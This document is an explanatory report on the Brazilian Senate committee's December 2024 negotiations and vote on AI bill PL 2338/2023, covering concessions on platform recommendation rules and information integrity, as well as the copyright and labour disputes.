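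## Why was the vote put off again on 3 December, and what was conceded to hold it on 5 December?

Viana postponed the vote because government and opposition senators objected to parts of Gomes's text. Before the committee voted two days later, Gomes removed the main provisions on online content, which Marcos Rogério had been attacking since July. He kept the copyright chapter, with changes, and refused to strengthen worker protections.

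### The dispute over online content

The June text classed the systems that internet companies use to produce, select, recommend and distribute content, such as a social network's feed, as high-risk if they were large-scale and largely automated. On 4 July Gomes narrowed this provision. According to the Senado Federal transcript, such a system would be high-risk only if its operation could pose a significant risk to the values listed in article 2 as the law's foundations.

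The provision was still in the text on 28 November. Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights organisation, describes it in *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) as a rule on algorithms that hold people's attention online, for cases where recommendations can do harm.

Two other articles referred to information integrity. Article 15's criteria for adding new uses to the high-risk list included risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism. Article 31, which Gomes described as a rule for generative AI, required developers to look for and reduce foreseeable risks, including those to information integrity, before selling a system.

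According to the Senado Federal transcript, Marcos Rogério told the committee on 9 July that he had gone through the text line by line and that less of it dealt with AI than with online networks as a whole and disinformation. Izalci Lucas said that replacing "artificial intelligence" with "internet" might leave the text much the same. He also suspected that the Supreme Court wanted the bill for reasons unrelated to innovation.

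In December Marcos Rogério made a more precise objection, to the text's wording on protecting the reliability, precision and consistency of information. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records him asking who would have the power to decide what was reliable or consistent. He feared a "ministry of truth" and said the government had already created something like one.

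Gomes had answered the general complaint on 4 July, when he told the committee that it was not voting on the "fake news bill", a separate proposal then in the Chamber, or on the new electoral code. Viana said the committee had removed the other matters that had come up along the way.

Their answer was partly right. A high-risk label would have brought stricter duties, and the provision, as Gomes described it, did not order companies to remove posts. But Viana overstated the point, because the changes Gomes read out later in the meeting still covered content recommendation.

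Rogério Carvalho thought integrity was the most important subject in the bill. He argued on 9 July that AI systems without it would distort everything that followed, including scientific articles and research. Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator from Pernambuco, developed the point in December, arguing that someone who pays for an article from an AI system should get accurate information. He said this was a matter for whoever produces the information, regardless of who might later spread it, and called the disagreement artificial.

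The two sides were largely talking about different things. Carvalho and Costa worried about whether AI output is accurate, a concern closest to article 31. Marcos Rogério worried about control over what people say online, which was closest to the rule on platforms. Gomes could have dropped the platform rule and kept article 31, but he dropped both.

### The postponement of 3 December

Senators filed 50 more amendments after Gomes finished his November text. He ruled on them in a new supplementary opinion, which the Senate added to the agenda at 12:40 on 3 December. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) gives 12:47 as the meeting time, so members had seven minutes to read the opinion. The notice of postponement followed at 16:02.

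Viana gave the two sides 48 hours to respond and scheduled the committee vote for 9 a.m. on Thursday, 5 December. Congresso em Foco reported that government and opposition senators had questioned two points, which it did not specify. Viana ruled out further amendments and reviews and said the vote would take place with or without an agreement. Pacheco had already put the bill on the full Senate's agenda for the same Thursday. In July, by contrast, Viana had delayed the vote without setting a new date.

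Information integrity was almost certainly one of the two points, since Brasil de Fato named it as the dispute behind the 5 December deal. The other was most likely copyright. Business groups were lobbying on it that afternoon, and Marcos Rogério later said he had discussed it with Gomes and had not insisted on his own amendment.

### Which concessions came first

Gomes had made most of the concessions before the 3 December postponement. That day's agenda lists the amendments he had already accepted, and the list he read out on 5 December differs only by Amendment 157. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) links to six report texts, one more than the earlier agenda, which shows that he filed a new version in between.

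| Change in the 5 December text | Amendments Gomes cited | Already in the 3 December opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet application systems removed from the high-risk list | 153 (Marcos Rogério), 165 (Mecias de Jesus), 183 (Izalci Lucas) | Yes |
| Information integrity and the related risks removed as a criterion for adding high-risk uses | 153 | Unclear |
| Article 31 deleted | 153 | Unclear |
| Article 77 added, to prevent readings of the law that restrict free expression | 157 (Marcos Rogério) | No |
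| Article 78 added, requiring the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating | 149 (Nelsinho Trad), 158 (Marcos Rogério) | Probably |

The two unclear entries depend on Amendment 153. Gomes had accepted part of it by 3 December, but he could have accepted more later without changing the list.

This order of events suggests why both sides were unhappy on 3 December. The government's senators had just lost the platform rule, and Marcos Rogério did not yet have his free-expression clause.

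Gomes said on 5 December that the platform rule was too generic and that its technical imprecision could harm important sectors and free expression. He rejected Amendments 177 and 179, which would have kept or altered the rule. He also rejected Amendment 189, which would have classified large-scale distribution or amplification of content as high-risk on services open to minors. He said article 13 already protected minors by banning AI systems made to produce or spread child sexual abuse material. That hardly addresses the amendment's purpose, because a feed can harm a teenager without involving such material.

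Gomes also rejected amendment 154, which dealt with a subject similar to that of amendment 153. This kept the closing words of article 42, on reporting serious incidents.

Article 77 probably matters more than its late arrival suggests, because without it a regulator could have tried to put recommendation systems back on the high-risk list. Gomes kept that list open to additions by regulators, this time arguing that a closed list would give unlisted sectors an unfair advantage. He did accept part of Amendment 172, which makes regulators justify their additions.

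The amendment behind article 77 seems designed to prevent this. Pulitzer Center's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, an unnumbered text attributed to Marcos Rogério, fits Gomes's description of Amendment 157. It would allow only specific legislation to regulate the circulation of online content where free expression is at stake, including the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. If the final wording is similar, regulating platform feeds would require another law.

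Information integrity remained one of the law's foundations. Brasil de Fato quotes the passage, which still refers to the reliability, precision and consistency of information. Marcos Rogério read these same words to the committee as an example of what he had got removed, so he overstated his success.

Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, said Gomes had cut a rather confused provision and left the principle intact. André Fernandes, director of a law and technology institute in Recife, called the cuts a further dilution of the text but thought they might have little effect because the foundation remained. The foundation can influence how judges and regulators read the rest of the law, but unlike article 31, it gives developers no specific task. The cuts therefore probably weakened the bill more than Randolfe and Fernandes implied.

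Gomes announced another concession on 5 December, one that had little to do with speech. He had partly accepted ten amendments to remove "excessive requirements" from the algorithmic impact assessment, all of which he had rejected on 4 July. He presented the change as a correction, saying he had accepted the amendments earlier without mentioning it. He did not say which requirements he had removed.

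### Copyright

The copyright chapter gives rights to creators whose work AI developers mine or use for training. Gomes said on 28 November that it would ensure creators received recognition and payment, according to the Senado Federal transcript. In July he had rejected eight amendments on copyright and told the SIA and the relevant sector regulator to set up a controlled trial of rules on transparency and payment. He argued then that creators had no rights in practice while senators debated which rights they should have.

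Thirteen business groups asked the Senate to adjust the rules, according to ABES, the software companies' association, which was one of them. Their letter, Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), is marked 5 p.m. on 3 December, about an hour after the notice of postponement. It presents the issue as a matter of Brazil's competitiveness in AI.

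Marcos Rogério agreed that creators needed protection but wanted to put it in the copyright law. He warned that two special laws on the same subject could conflict, leaving judges to decide which prevailed. He offered to help pass a separate copyright bill urgently so both laws could be ready together.

In July, Pontes thought the AI law should deal with copyright in the databases that AI systems use, and the copyright law should deal with AI's effects on copyright. That view would have allowed rules on training data to stay in the bill, although he had also filed amendments to the copyright provisions.

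Costa defended the chapter by comparing creative work to the iron a metal industry needs. He said industries have always fought over access to their raw materials, but this one comes from individual people, and companies should not use it without paying them. Randolfe read out the names of artists who had signed a letter of support, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque and Fernanda Torres.

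Gomes accepted one copyright amendment in full, number 191 by Efraim Filho, and parts of seven others. He rejected four. He said the result balanced the interests of the affected sectors without unduly restricting copyright, but he did not explain what had changed. The business groups won some adjustments, while the copyright chapter that artists wanted stayed in the bill.

### Labour

Workers' advocates got less. In July Gomes had accepted part of Contarato's Amendment 53. Under the text, a council within the SIA would work with the labour ministry to assess AI's effects on the workforce and limit the harm. Gomes joked on 9 July that Contarato wanted to hold a constituent assembly inside the AI report.

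On 28 November Gomes again cited Amendment 53, this time for a guideline on training and continuing education for workers. He also partly accepted five amendments on the same subject (140 and 142 to 145), one by Izalci Lucas and four by Mecias de Jesus, but on 5 December he listed all five as rejected. This probably changed little for workers, since he kept the training guideline under Contarato's amendment.

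Gomes rejected Amendments 152, 180 and 188. He said that the text offered minimum guarantees and was only meant to guide public policy, and that the executive branch was the right place to develop the debate.

Costa wanted workers to have a right to human review of decisions that algorithms make about them. He said that app workers already lose their place without knowing why, and that a recruitment system could select only white candidates or dismiss someone for the smallest mistake. He supported the report, though he acknowledged that it did not fully include his proposal.

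### Who backed the text

Data Privacy Brasil supported a vote on the November version, although it regretted what it called setbacks for workers' rights and for the protection against automation that the constitution promises. It warned senators not to delete the copyright chapter, widen the exemptions for development and prototyping, or remove the platform rule. Its statement is dated 3 December, the day Gomes published an opinion that removed that rule, so its support can't be read as approval of the text the committee passed.

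The same caution applies to the groups Gomes thanked on 5 December. He named the banks' federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the cultural and broadcasting sectors, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. But two members of that coalition, Data Privacy Brasil and Fernandes, had objected to cuts in the text.

Gomes also thanked the CNI, which he said had indicated that it agreed with the text while making recommendations. In the run-up to the vote planned for 3 December, Brasil de Fato had listed the CNI, along with Google and Meta, among the bill's opponents.

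Google and Meta had reason to be pleased. According to Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024), large technology companies had lobbied intensely against the platform rule, their main concern.

### The vote of 5 December

The meeting opened at 10:12, more than an hour late. Seventeen members attended, counting Viana. Pontes, who wrote the alternative text, was absent and took no part in the final debate or vote. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024) records his absence under a request to the Senate's governing board, which suggests that he had permission to be away.

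Eight senators spoke after Gomes, and none opposed approval. Izalci thanked Gomes for accepting ten of his amendments and said that the bill no longer restricted technological innovation as he had feared. Zenaide Maia, a senator for Rio Grande do Norte, said that someone had used AI to imitate her face and voice in a request to mayors, and that some of them had believed it. Rodrigo Cunha was content for the vote to go ahead, though he complained that Gomes had rejected most of his amendments.

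The senators agreed more on holding the committee vote than on the content of the law. Each side could let the report pass because it expected another chance to change it in the full Senate. Randolfe announced that the government's side would challenge Amendments 153 and 157 there, and Marcos Rogério said he would reopen the copyright question. Rogério Carvalho also suggested leaving the remaining differences for the floor.

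Just before the vote, Viana said on behalf of all the committee's senators that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity. This was an odd thing to say for all of them, because Marcos Rogério had just explained at length why he had fought to remove the concept of information integrity. Viana held a symbolic vote, which records no individual positions. Nobody objected, and the committee approved the report and two requests for urgent treatment in the full Senate. The meeting ended at 11:30.

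### In the full Senate

Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024) lists the bill on the full Senate's agenda that same day. The senators approved the urgency request but asked for more time to study the text, so the vote moved to the following week. On 10 December, the Liberal Party's leadership requested a separate vote on one amendment, and party leaders asked for another debate session, according to Senado Federal's log (2024). Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the Senate approved the bill that day and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.
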